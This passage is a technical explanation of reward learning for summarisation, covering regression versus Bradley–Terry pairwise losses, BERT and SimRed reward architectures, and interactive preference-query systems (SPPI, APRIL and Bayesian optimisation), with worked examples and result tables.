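On their own, the two functions learned from human scores produced worse summaries than the plain divergence, though one was worse by only 0.01. Peyrard and Gurevych blame the narrow range of the training data. Assessors had judged about 50 summaries per topic, and these covered only a small part of the possible feature values. The search soon reaches summaries unlike any the assessors judged, and the function may overrate them.

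To fill the gaps, they generated 100 summaries per topic for each feature, with values of that feature ranging from very low to very high. They labelled these summaries with ROUGE-2 recall and fitted the third function to the labels. This function has half the weight of the Pyramid function in the weighted sum. ROUGE was good enough here to stop bad summaries from getting high scores, though it may be poor at choosing between two decent ones.

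Böhm and colleagues trained their reward only on rated summaries, without this kind of safeguard. As a baseline, they retrained the feature-based method on the CNN/DailyMail ratings, and it agreed with people less well than ROUGE did.

### Two loss functions

Böhm and colleagues distinguish a reward from an evaluation metric. A metric should correctly rank summaries of every quality, type and genre, while a reward can be specific to one task and mainly needs to distinguish the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. But neither of their loss functions reflects this priority, since both weight an error on the two worst summaries of an article the same as an error on the two best.

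Let R*(x, y) be the average human rating of summary y for article x, and let R(x, y) be the score from the network. There are N = 5 summaries for each article in the training set X. The regression loss is the mean squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{MSE}}=\frac{1}{|X|\,N}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[R^*(x,y_i)-R(x,y_i)\right]^2$$

The alternative uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If we write each strength as e^r, where r is the network's score for the summary, the probability becomes

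$$P(y_i\succ y_j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

This is the same logistic curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to the answers of their 12 users, with the noise constant m equal to 1. The reward needs no separate constant because training sets the scale of the scores, and shrinking all the scores has the same effect as increasing m. Gao and colleagues started from known utilities, but reward learning starts from the choices and fits scores that make them probable.

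The pairwise loss, a form of cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human preference:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{CE}}=-\frac{1}{|X|\,N(N-1)/2}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{i<j}\Big\{\mathbb{1}[R^*_i>R^*_j]\log P(y_i\succ y_j)+\mathbb{1}[R^*_j>R^*_i]\log P(y_j\succ y_i)\Big\}$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

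### A worked example

Take an invented article with five rated summaries, partway through training:

| Summary | Average human rating | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| E | −0.6 | −0.8 |

The regression loss compares the two columns directly. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.04, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.04, with an average of 0.17.

For the pairwise loss, the five summaries make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. People rated A above B, and the network's scores differ by 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. The loss on this pair is therefore

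$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.0}}=-\log 0.731=0.313$$

The other pairs work in the same way:

| Human preference | Score difference | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| A over D | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| A over E | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| B and C tied | – | – | 0 |
| B over D | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| B over E | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| C over D | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
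| C over E | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| D over E | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The total is 3.60, and dividing by ten gives a loss of 0.36. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred summary's score in each pair and lowering the other's. The size of the push for each pair is one minus its probability in the table, so it is 0.60 for B and D, which the network ranks in the wrong order, but only 0.12 for A and E.

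B and C have the same rating, so both conditions in the formula are false and the pair adds nothing to the loss. The loss therefore doesn't penalise the 0.7 difference between the network's scores for them. Counting a tie as half a preference in each direction would have pulled the two scores together. Ties are probably common in the real data, since the average of five ratings on a three-point scale can take only 11 values, and the average of two can take only five.

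The pairwise loss also discards the size of each rating gap. A's lead of 0.4 over B counts as a definite preference, just like its lead of 1.4 over E. This is risky when ratings are noisy. Even with five raters per summary, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 0.33, so many preferences based on gaps of 0.2 must be wrong. Such errors affect regression less, because a rating that is off by 0.2 moves the target by only 0.2. Still, in most of the tests by Böhm and colleagues, rewards trained with the pairwise loss matched human judgments slightly better. They attribute this to the loss training the reward to rank summaries correctly.

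### Learning from preferences, and the missing constant

Regression needs a number as its target, so it cannot learn from a preference alone. The pairwise loss uses only which summary is better, so it could equally well be used with choices like those the 12 users made. Böhm and colleagues mention this option but did not try it, and they derived all their preferences from ratings. The 500 articles yield up to 5,000 pairs, but these contain no more information than the 2,500 average ratings used to produce them.

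The disadvantage of the pairwise loss is that it fixes the scores of an article's summaries only relative to one another. If we add the same amount c to all of them, it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r_i+c}}{e^{r_i+c}+e^{r_j+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{r_i}}{e^{c}\left(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}\right)}=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

In the example above, adding 3 to all five scores leaves the pairwise loss at 0.36 but raises the squared error from 0.17 to 10.49. The pairwise loss also stays the same if the amount added differs from article to article. *Poolwise* (2026) makes the same argument for reward models of language-model output, where the user's prompt takes the place of the article. A shift that depends only on the prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the ranking of the responses, while a regression loss pulls the average score for each prompt towards the average rating.

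The missing constant is mostly harmless in reinforcement learning. An input-specific policy only compares summaries of the same source. For a cross-input policy, adding a constant for each article changes the expected reward of every possible policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, although large constants can make training noisier. But these scores can't reliably show that one article has a better summary than another, or support a single pass mark for all articles.

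Ignoring a topic's average rating may even help. Some topics get higher ratings for reasons unrelated to which of two summaries is better, and a regression has to fit these differences too. Peyrard and colleagues had already adjusted the human scores so that every topic had the same mean. They used regression for simplicity, but expected a model trained to rank summaries to transfer better to new topics.

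### Encoding the article and the summary

In the main design, an encoder turns the article into one vector and the summary into another. The network joins the two vectors end to end and passes them through one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. A final linear layer produces the score. Böhm and colleagues tried three encoders:

- CNN-RNN applies convolutional filters to runs of one to ten words and keeps each filter's strongest response, which gives a vector for each sentence. A recurrent network (an LSTM with 600 units) then processes the sentences in reverse order, so the opening of the article, usually its most important part in news, comes last.
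- PMeans-RNN replaces the filters with averages that need no training, and passes the results to an LSTM.
- BERT-Large is a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. The encoding is the final-layer vector at a special marker that stands before the first word.

The averages in PMeans are power means. For the values x₁ to x_n of one vector component across the words of a sentence, the power mean is

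$$M_p=\left(\frac{x_1^p+\dots+x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean with p = 1 is the ordinary average, and a higher p gives more weight to large values. For the values 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.50 with p = 1 and 0.58 with p = 2. It approaches the maximum, 0.8, as p goes to infinity and the minimum, 0.2, as p goes to minus infinity. Böhm and colleagues used all four settings and joined the results, because a plain average would blur the contribution of a single distinctive word.

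BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many news articles are longer, so the researchers moved a window along each long text in steps of 128 tokens. An 800-token article, for example, takes four windows, starting at tokens 1, 129, 257 and 385. Most of the text appears in more than one window, so few passages lose their context at a window's edge.

Böhm and colleagues trained only the small network on top of BERT and kept BERT's own weights frozen. They give two reasons. Fine-tuning hundreds of millions of weights on such a small dataset risks overfitting. It would also have taken a lot of computing power, because the sliding window requires several passes through BERT for every long article at each training step. The small network still has about 2.1 million weights, because it takes two vectors of 1,024 numbers each and has 1,024 hidden units.

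With BERT frozen, each text needs encoding only once. The code that Böhm and colleagues published therefore saves all the vectors to a file and then trains a model on them. Its instructions describe that model as linear, whereas the paper describes a network with a hidden layer. The difference matters when training uses the pairwise loss. A strictly linear model adds a weighted sum of the entries in the article's vector to a weighted sum of those in the summary's vector. The article's part is the same for every summary of that article, so it cancels like the constant c above and doesn't affect which summary scores higher. Such a model could learn to recognise clumsy or repetitive writing, but not whether a summary matches its source. The hidden layer lets the article affect the ranking, though the loss does not guarantee that it will.

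Reward models for chatbots still use the same loss, usually with far larger networks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production use, trains the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. The resulting reward model supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) is closer to the design with frozen BERT, with a small trainable network on top of a frozen one-billion-parameter language model. After training on 8,000 preference pairs, it ordered only 60–61% of them correctly.

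### SimRed

The second architecture, SimRed (for "similarity" and "redundancy"), has the comparison between summary and source built in. It encodes every sentence separately and calculates

$$R_{\text{SimRed}}(x,y)=\alpha\,\text{Sim}(x,y)-(1-\alpha)\,\text{Red}(y)$$

$$\text{Sim}(x,y)=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,\,j}\cos(s_i,d_j), \qquad \text{Red}(y)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k<l}\cos^2(s_k,s_l)$$

Here the s's are the vectors of the summary's N sentences, and the d's are the vectors of the article's M sentences. Sim is the average similarity between summary and article, and Red is the average squared similarity between pairs of summary sentences. With α = 0.85, similarity to the article gets most of the weight.

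Suppose an article has three sentences. One summary sentence has similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 to them, and another has 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. The average of these six similarities is 0.45. If the two summary sentences have a similarity of 0.4 to each other, the score is 0.85 × 0.45 − 0.15 × 0.4² = 0.36. Replacing the second sentence with a copy of the first raises the average similarity to 0.50, but the redundancy term rises from 0.16 to 1 and the score falls to 0.28.

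The formula closely resembles the hand-made reward of Ryang and Abekawa, which also subtracted redundancy from relevance and gave relevance a weight of 0.9. Unlike theirs, SimRed learns how to measure similarity. Training adjusts the convolutional filters or, for power means and BERT, an extra layer on top of the fixed sentence vectors. People's ratings can therefore change which sentences count as similar, but not the formula's form or the value of α, which the researchers chose in a pilot study.

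With this fixed structure, the model does not have to learn from 500 articles that a summary should resemble its source, but the structure also has drawbacks. Because the first term averages over the whole article, it favours sentences moderately similar to all of it over a sentence that captures one crucial fact. The scores of two summaries also can never differ by more than 1.85, so the Bradley–Terry formula always gives a preference probability below 0.87, however obvious the choice.

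SimRed agreed with people better than the main design when both used convolutional or power-mean encoders, but clearly worse when both used BERT. Frozen BERT with the hidden-layer network and the pairwise loss was the best combination overall, and Böhm and colleagues chose it as the reward for their summarisers.

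## Choosing which summary pairs to show the user: the APRIL system

Böhm and colleagues fitted their reward once, to ratings of 2,500 summaries, and could then apply it to any news article. An interactive summariser serves one user who wants a summary of one document cluster, and it has to learn that user's preferences from only a handful of answers. At the pace of the 12-person study, 100 answers would take well over an hour.

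Gao and colleagues argue that a single model for all users and topics would not work, because what counts as important depends on both. The fact that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy belongs in a summary about the assassination, but matters less in one about Kennedy's childhood. A reader new to the subject also needs that fact more than someone who has studied the subject for years. Their system therefore starts from scratch for each user and document cluster. It uses no reference summaries.

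Because the user answers so few questions, it matters which pairs the system asks about. If two good summaries are close in quality, a correct answer helps the system find the best one, but the user often chooses wrongly. Answers about very different summaries are more reliable, but the system could often have predicted them.

### SPPI: one gradient step per answer

Gao and colleagues wanted to improve on a method they call SPPI (Structured Prediction from Partial Information), which was developed for tasks such as machine translation. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) wanted a translation program to learn from users who only say which of two translations is better.

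The program describes each output y by a list of features φ(y) and gives it a score u(y) = w·φ(y), where w is a list of weights to learn. It draws a pair of outputs with probability

$$P(y_i,y_j)=\frac{e^{u(y_i)-u(y_j)}}{\sum_{p,q}e^{u(y_p)-u(y_q)}}=\frac{e^{u(y_i)}}{\sum_p e^{u(y_p)}}\cdot\frac{e^{-u(y_j)}}{\sum_q e^{-u(y_q)}}$$

The right-hand side shows that this amounts to two separate draws, one favouring high scores and the other favouring low scores. Most questions therefore compare an output that the program scores highly with one that it scores low. A pair with an estimated gap of 3 is e^2.8 ≈ 16 times as likely to be shown as a pair with a gap of 0.2.

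After each answer, the program changes its weights once:

$$w \leftarrow w-\gamma\,\Delta\,\Big(\phi(y_i)-\phi(y_j)-\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(y_i)-\phi(y_j)\big]\Big)$$

Here γ is the step size, and 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs the program could draw. With yes-or-no feedback, Δ is 1 if the user prefers y_j, the output drawn as the worse one, and 0 otherwise. The program therefore becomes less likely to draw such pairs when the user contradicts its ranking, and does not change when the user confirms it.

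Sokolov and colleagues tested this on French-to-English translation, using a program that was trained on European Parliament proceedings and had to adapt to news commentary. They simulated the user by comparing each translation with a human one. The pairwise method needed 115,000 iterations, while two methods that learn from numerical scores needed 281,000 and 370,000. The pairwise method raised the BLEU score, a measure of n-gram overlap with human translations, from 0.265 to 0.273. Training directly on human translations of news commentary gave 0.283. On a second task, finding noun phrases in sentences, the pairwise method took 4.7 million iterations, although it started that task with no prior training.

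Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, adapted the method to neural translation. A neural translator produces one word at a time, and favouring unlikely words throughout the second translation gave nonsense, so they did this at only one random position. The pairwise runs took 8,000 to 69,000 iterations and gained up to 1.79 BLEU points (on a scale of 0 to 100) on news commentary, but nothing significant on TED talks. Runs with numerical feedback gained up to 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks, but took hundreds of thousands of iterations.

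Gao and colleagues wrote in 2018 that SPPI needs at least hundreds of thousands of rounds, which overstates the requirement for some of these runs. Still, even 8,000 answers are far more than one person will give. They offer two explanations:

- SPPI quickly separates good outputs from bad ones, but it rarely compares two good outputs, so it is slow to find the best.
- It uses each answer for one gradient step and then forgets it.

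The update rule adds a third, because answers that confirm the current ranking have no effect. However, these experiments trained one model on many sentences, and the translation model started with about 200,000 active features. Choosing a summary for one cluster is a smaller problem, so the iteration counts do not show how many answers SPPI would need for that task.

### A reward based on the share of candidates beaten

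SPPI learns a distribution over pairs, whereas the user wants a single summary. Gao and colleagues therefore changed the objective. Their system is called APRIL, for Active Preference-based Reinforcement Learning. Its policy π produces one summary, and the reward is the share of all candidate summaries that the user would rank below it. If Y is the set of candidates, the expected reward is

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,r(y),\qquad r(y)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y'\in Y}\mathbb{1}[\,y\succ y'\,]$$

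where the symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the user prefers y to y′ and 0 if not. This is the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning, with r(y) as the reward of a finished summary.

In an invented example, a cluster of articles about a flood has four candidate summaries of two sentences each. The user cares most about the rescue, then the damage, and least about the weather.

| Summary | Its two sentences cover | Beats | Reward r |
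|---|---|---|---|
| A | damage, weather | C | 0.25 |
| B | rescue, damage | A, C, D | 0.75 |
| C | weather, weather | none | 0.00 |
| D | rescue, weather | A, C | 0.50 |

The best summary scores 0.75 because it cannot beat itself. With thousands of candidates, the top reward is almost exactly 1.

A policy that picks at random has an expected reward of 0.375. One that produces B 70% of the time, D 20% and A 10% has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.65. A policy reaches the maximum of 0.75 only if it always produces B. The task therefore has two parts, which are learning how the user would rank the candidates and finding the top-ranked summary.

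For the first part, the system does not have to show the user all six pairs. Suppose it counts the sentences on each subject and starts with a weight of zero for every subject. The user then prefers B to A. Both have a sentence on the damage and differ only in their other sentence. With a step size of 1, one gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss raises the weight for rescue to 0.5 and lowers the weight for weather to −0.5. The scores are now 0.5 for B, 0 for D, −0.5 for A and −1 for C, which is the correct order even though the user never saw C or D. Real clusters are much less tidy, but the system depends on this kind of generalisation because 5,000 candidates form about 12.5 million pairs.

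The second part needs no more answers from the user. Once the system has a ranking, it can calculate a reward for every summary it tries, so it can train for thousands of rounds on ten preferences, while SPPI can make only ten updates with them.

Because the reward depends only on the order of the candidates, APRIL can use any method that produces a ranking. But the reward ignores how much better one summary is than another. In a pool of 5,000, the rewards of the best candidate and the 51st differ by only 0.01, even if a reader would see a clear difference between the summaries.

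### From the candidate pool to a ranking

In the 2019 version, a session runs as follows:

1. Before the user arrives, the system builds a pool of 5,000 candidate summaries of up to 100 words by choosing sentences at random.
2. It represents each candidate by 200 numbers based on the word pairs it contains.
3. It shows the user two candidates and stores the user's choice.
4. It updates the weights with a gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss for all the answers so far, so early answers continue to count.
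5. It keeps the newer of the two summaries for the next comparison and pairs it with one that the user has not yet seen.
6. After the last answer, it ranks the pool and passes the ranking to a reinforcement learner, which builds the final summary.

Step 5 reduces how much the user has to read. To give ten answers, the user reads 11 summaries, compared with 20 for SPPI, which draws two new ones each time. Building the pool in advance also keeps the wait short, and every query strategy that Gao and colleagues tested chose the next question in under half a second.

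Ten yes-or-no answers cannot determine 200 weights, so Gao and colleagues combine the learned score with a heuristic h that requires no answers:

$$\hat{U}(y)=(1-\beta)\,h(y)+\beta\,w\cdot\phi(y)$$

In APRIL, the heuristic score h is the hand-made reward of Ryang and Abekawa. Suppose one summary has a heuristic score of 6 and a learned score of 2, while another has 4 and 5. With β = 0.3, the first summary ranks higher, at 4.8 to 4.3, but with β = 0.7 the second ranks higher, at 4.7 to 3.2.

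In 2018, Gao and colleagues used these two values, 0.3 for ten answers and 0.7 for 100, since the learned score becomes more reliable with more answers. Early on, they needed the heuristic because no query strategy beat it after ten answers when they ranked summaries by the learned score alone. The 2019 version set β to 0.5 throughout, so the heuristic had the same weight after 100 answers as after ten.

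APRIL would probably have done better with a heuristic other than Ryang and Abekawa's formula. In the same group's reward-learning paper, the Jensen–Shannon divergence matched the ROUGE-based ranking on DUC 2004 far better than the formula did. Its correlation without any user input was 0.570, nearly as high as APRIL's best result on those clusters after 100 perfect answers, which was 0.587. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the formula scored about twice as high in the APRIL one, but APRIL might have needed many fewer questions if it had started from the divergence.

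### Comparing query strategies

The 2018 experiments compared four ways of choosing a pair:

- Random sampling.
- SPPI's sampling rule, but with Bradley–Terry updates in place of SPPI's own.
- Uncertainty sampling, which asks about the summaries whose quality the system is least sure of.
- A method by Jamieson and Nowak, which assumes that preferences depend on each summary's distance from an unknown reference point. It asks about pairs that narrow down where this point lies.

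To measure uncertainty, the system converts a summary's score u into p = 1/(1 + e^−u) and takes the smaller of p and 1 − p. A score of 0 gives the maximum, 0.5, and a score of 2 or −2 gives 0.12, so in practice the rule picks summaries with scores near zero. But a score of zero has no special meaning, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. The measure also does not depend on how many similar summaries the user has already judged. Gao and colleagues describe p as the probability that the summary is the best in the cluster, but it cannot be, because the values for thousands of candidates would add up to far more than 1.

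Even so, it worked well. Gao and colleagues ranked 10,000 random summaries for each of the 50 DUC 2004 clusters and calculated the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the simulated user's true ranking. The heuristic alone had a correlation of 0.304.

| Simulated user | SPPI sampling, 10 answers | Uncertainty, 10 answers | Random, 100 answers | SPPI sampling, 100 answers | Uncertainty, 100 answers |
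|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.353 | 0.370 | 0.377 | 0.490 | 0.587 |
| Constant noise, c = 0.1 | 0.339 | 0.351 | 0.363 | 0.459 | 0.549 |
| Constant noise, c = 0.3 | 0.320 | 0.337 | 0.312 | 0.396 | 0.476 |
| Logistic noise, m = 0.3 | 0.318 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.404 | 0.467 |
| Logistic noise, m = 1 | 0.308 | 0.310 | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.331 |

Jamieson and Nowak's method did about as well as random sampling. Uncertainty sampling significantly outperformed the other strategies with every user except the noisiest, for whom it tied with SPPI's rule. That user often misjudges close pairs, and SPPI mostly avoids showing such pairs.

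A hundred perfect answers raised the correlation by 0.283, compared with only 0.027 for a hundred answers from the noisiest user. With the user fitted in 2019, whose noise lies between that of the two logistic users, uncertainty sampling would probably have reached a correlation between 0.31 and 0.34 after ten answers and between 0.33 and 0.47 after 100.

In 2019, Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on DUC 2001 with the fitted user and added three strategies. One looks for large utility gaps. Another, diversity, picks the new summary whose word pairs differ most from those of the old one:

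$$\text{div}(y,y')=1-\cos\big(\phi(y),\phi(y')\big)$$

The third, density, favours summaries that closely resemble at least one other candidate, to avoid wasting questions on outliers. The researchers also tried weighted mixtures of these three and uncertainty, 56 combinations in all when the single strategies are included. These are the main results:

| Strategy | 50 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
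| No questions, heuristic only | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| SPPI sampling | 0.275 | 0.289 |
| Uncertainty | 0.285 | 0.303 |
| Diversity | 0.297 | 0.319 |
| Best mixture | 0.298 | 0.320 |

Random sampling and Jamieson and Nowak's method both stayed below 0.25. The best mixture gave diversity a weight of 0.6, and density and uncertainty 0.2 each. Its lead over diversity alone was not significant, so Gao and colleagues used diversity alone from then on. This does not contradict the 2018 result, because uncertainty sampling still beat SPPI's rule and diversity was not among the 2018 strategies.

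Gao and colleagues give two reasons why diversity worked well. Dissimilar summaries tend to differ more in quality, so users answer more accurately, and the questions cover more of the candidate pool. But the formula uses nothing that the system has learned. Whichever summary the user prefers, the newer one stays for the next comparison, and its opponent depends only on word pairs. Apart from ties, the first summary therefore determines the whole list of questions before the user answers any. For users as noisy as these, a fixed list of questions spread across the candidate pool worked better than the adaptive strategies in the test.

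The correlation rose slowly with every strategy. The second 50 answers raised it by only about 0.02, and a correlation of 0.32 is still weak after more than an hour of a user's time. This may be partly because the heuristic, with a correlation of only 0.194, still made up half of the score.

### ROUGE scores of the finished summaries

A weak ranking can still improve the summary if it places some good candidates near the top. The next table gives the ROUGE-1 recall of the finished summaries in the 2019 simulations. The APRIL figures are for the neural reinforcement learner, the better of the two. The last column gives the same learner's recall when its reward was the simulated user's true utility, which a real system never has.

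| Dataset | System | No answers | 10 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers | True utility as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2001 | SPPI | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.325 | 0.325 | – |
| | APRIL | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.345 | 0.357 | 0.452 |
| DUC 2002 | SPPI | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.351 | 0.351 | – |
| | APRIL | 0.350 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.374 | 0.483 |
| DUC 2004 | SPPI | 0.372 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.381 | – |
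| | APRIL | 0.373 | 0.388 | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.492 |

On DUC 2001, ten answers closed 0.014 of the 0.127 gap between the heuristic and the true utility, or about 11%. A hundred answers closed about 25%. The corresponding figures are 8% and 18% for DUC 2002, and 13% and 29% for DUC 2004. The gap narrowed on all three datasets, but most of it remained after a hundred answers.

The gain from 100 simulated answers is also only slightly larger than the difference between two implementations of the same system. On DUC 2004, the system by Rioux and colleagues and the Darmstadt group's re-implementation differ by 0.031 in ROUGE-1.

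APRIL improved faster when users answered more accurately. In the 2018 simulations, ten perfect answers raised its ROUGE-1 on DUC 2004 from 0.372 to 0.410, while SPPI reached 0.392 after 100. With the noisiest user, APRIL reached 0.388 after ten answers and 0.391 after 100.

The overall correlation is also a poor guide to the quality of the final summary. Going from ten to 100 perfect answers raised the correlation from 0.370 to 0.587, but ROUGE-1 only from 0.410 to 0.415. This is probably because the correlation is measured over a pool of random summaries, most of them mediocre, while the search depends mainly on which summaries rank highest. Ranking the poor summaries more accurately improves the correlation without giving the user a better summary.

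APRIL clearly beats SPPI in all these experiments, but the two systems differ in several ways. In the 2018 comparison of query strategies, Gao and colleagues kept SPPI's sampling rule but replaced its updates and added the heuristic. After ten answers from the perfect user, this version scored 0.353, close to the 0.370 for uncertainty sampling. APRIL's lead at small budgets is therefore probably due more to how it uses the answers than to which questions it asks. Gao and colleagues credit the heuristic, which makes the system more robust to noise, and the unlimited number of training rounds. SPPI has no comparable protection against noise, and on DUC 2001, ten answers from the noisiest user left it slightly worse than the heuristic alone, at 0.314 against 0.323.

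All of these simulations use ROUGE both to determine the user's preferences and to score the finished summaries. They do not test the original aim of adapting to one reader, because the simulated user's preferences come from an average over several reference summaries.

### Tests with people

In 2018, Gao and colleagues ran their first test with people, asking seven participants to compare summaries from APRIL and SPPI for three clusters. All seven preferred APRIL's summary every time. For the DUC 2002 cluster, APRIL's summary had an average rating of 4.14 out of 5, and SPPI's had 2.14. But both systems had learned from ten answers by the perfect simulated user, not from the participants. The test therefore supports using ROUGE to choose between these summaries, but does not show how well either system learns from real answers.

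In 2019, Gao and colleagues asked seven people to use APRIL on three clusters, about the removal of Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin, the impeachment of President Clinton, and John Lennon. For each cluster, each person gave ten preferences and then chose between two finished summaries, one made with those preferences and one made with the heuristic alone.

In a second test, seven people compared APRIL's summaries with SPPI's. The researchers randomly picked two APRIL summaries per cluster from the first test. Two other people had answered ten questions per cluster to produce the SPPI summaries.

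| Cluster | Preferred APRIL with their answers to APRIL without | Preferred APRIL to SPPI | Average rating, APRIL | Average rating, SPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint Charlie | 85.7% | 50% | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Clinton | 71.4% | 82% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Lennon | 57.1% | 75% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The percentages in the first test correspond to six, five and four of the seven users, or 15 of 21 choices. If every choice had been a coin toss, there would have been about a 4% chance of 15 or more favouring the summary made with the user's answers. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies because the same people made several of the choices. The result is encouraging, but a few different answers would have removed the effect.

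The second test shows a clearer advantage on two of the clusters, where the difference in ratings was statistically significant. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Checkpoint Charlie cluster was easy for both systems because it covers a single short event, while the other two cover several events or a long period. That is plausible, but three clusters are too few to test it. Both systems' Checkpoint Charlie summaries also end with the fragment "U.S. Army Sgt.", presumably because the software mistook the abbreviation for the end of a sentence, and choosing among such candidates cannot fix faults of this kind.

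The second test does not measure personalisation either, because the whole group judged summaries made from individual users' answers. A summary that suited its own user perfectly could have lost if that user had unusual interests. Users judged summaries made from their own answers only in the first test, which compared them with summaries made without any answers. To tell whether the system had learned one person's taste or what most readers like, the researchers would also have had to show each user a summary made from someone else's answers.

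## Looking for the best summary with Bayesian optimisation

APRIL uses its questions to rank the whole candidate pool, although the user wants only one summary. A question that settles whether a bad summary ranks 4,000th or 4,500th wastes the user's time. *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* (Simpson, Gao and Gurevych, 2019) therefore aims to find the best candidate instead of ranking them all.

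Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the maximum of an unknown function when each measurement takes a lot of time or effort. Here the function gives each summary's utility to the user, and a measurement is one noisy answer about a pair of summaries. The method needs a model that estimates the utilities and their margins of error, and a rule, called an acquisition function, that uses both to choose the next pair to ask about.

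### Utilities with a margin of error

APRIL's uncertainty sampling picks summaries with scores near zero, but as Simpson and colleagues point out, a mediocre summary can keep such a score however often the user has judged it. A comparison can be hard to predict because the system has too few answers from the user, or because the two summaries are equally good and the user's choice is random. Another question helps only in the first case, and a single score can't distinguish between them.

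Gaussian process preference learning, which Chu and Ghahramani introduced in 2005, separates these two cases. It gives each candidate an estimated utility and a variance, and each pair a covariance, which is high if the two have similar features. When the user prefers one summary to another, the winner's estimate rises, the loser's falls, and the uncertainty about both shrinks. The estimates for similar candidates move in the same direction by a smaller amount, while those for dissimilar candidates hardly change.

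The predicted chance that the user prefers summary a to summary b is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\hat f_a-\hat f_b}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),\qquad v=C_{aa}+C_{bb}-2C_{ab}$$

Here f̂ is an estimated utility, C_aa and C_bb are the variances, C_ab is the covariance, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The 1 under the root represents the user's random errors, and v is the system's uncertainty about the difference in utility.

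Suppose two estimated utilities differ by 0.8. If the system knew both utilities exactly, v would be 0 and the better summary would have a 79% chance of winning. With v = 4.25, the predicted chance drops to 64%. More answers can reduce v, but even at v = 0 the user would pick the worse summary 21% of the time.

### Expected improvement

The most successful acquisition function in the experiments compares the current favourite, b, with the candidate that offers the largest expected improvement on it. If candidate a is better than b, the improvement is the difference between their utilities. If a is worse, the system keeps b and the improvement is zero. The average over all the possible utilities is

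$$\text{Imp}(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,f_a-f_b)\big]=\sqrt{v}\,\big[z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)\big],\qquad z=\frac{\hat f_a-\hat f_b}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Take five invented summaries with no covariance between them:

| Summary | Estimated utility | Standard deviation | Chance of being better than A | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (favourite) | 2.0 | 0.5 | – | – |
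| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| C | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| E | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

For C, v is 0.5² + 2.0² = 4.25, so √v = 2.06 and z = −0.8/2.06 = −0.39. The expected improvement is 2.06 × (−0.39 × 0.35 + 0.37) = 0.48. B has a higher estimate than C, but if B turns out better than A, the average margin will be only 0.4, compared with 1.4 for C. The system therefore asks the user to compare A with C.

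APRIL's uncertainty sampling would compare D with E, because their scores are nearest to zero, even though neither is likely to be the best. Expected improvement also avoids near-copies of the favourite. The errors in the estimates of two almost identical summaries cancel out, so v is close to zero and there is little to gain.

Simpson and colleagues tested three other acquisition functions with the same model:

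- Pair uncertainty chooses the pair whose outcome is closest to 50–50. In the example, these are B and C.
- Information gain chooses the pair whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about all the utilities.
- Thompson sampling draws one random set of utilities that is compatible with the answers so far and takes the winner. It then adds the opponent that promises the most information.

Thompson sampling explores more than expected improvement, which can overlook a good candidate if its estimate is both too low and too confident.

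### A pre-trained scorer as the starting point

In APRIL, the heuristic does not affect the questions, because the system combines it with the learned scores only after the last answer. Simpson and colleagues instead use a scorer's predictions as the prior mean, the model's estimate of each candidate's utility before the user answers any questions. All the candidates start with the same variance. Expected improvement therefore begins by comparing the scorer's top-ranked candidate with another highly ranked one that differs from it.

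### Question answering with ten comparisons

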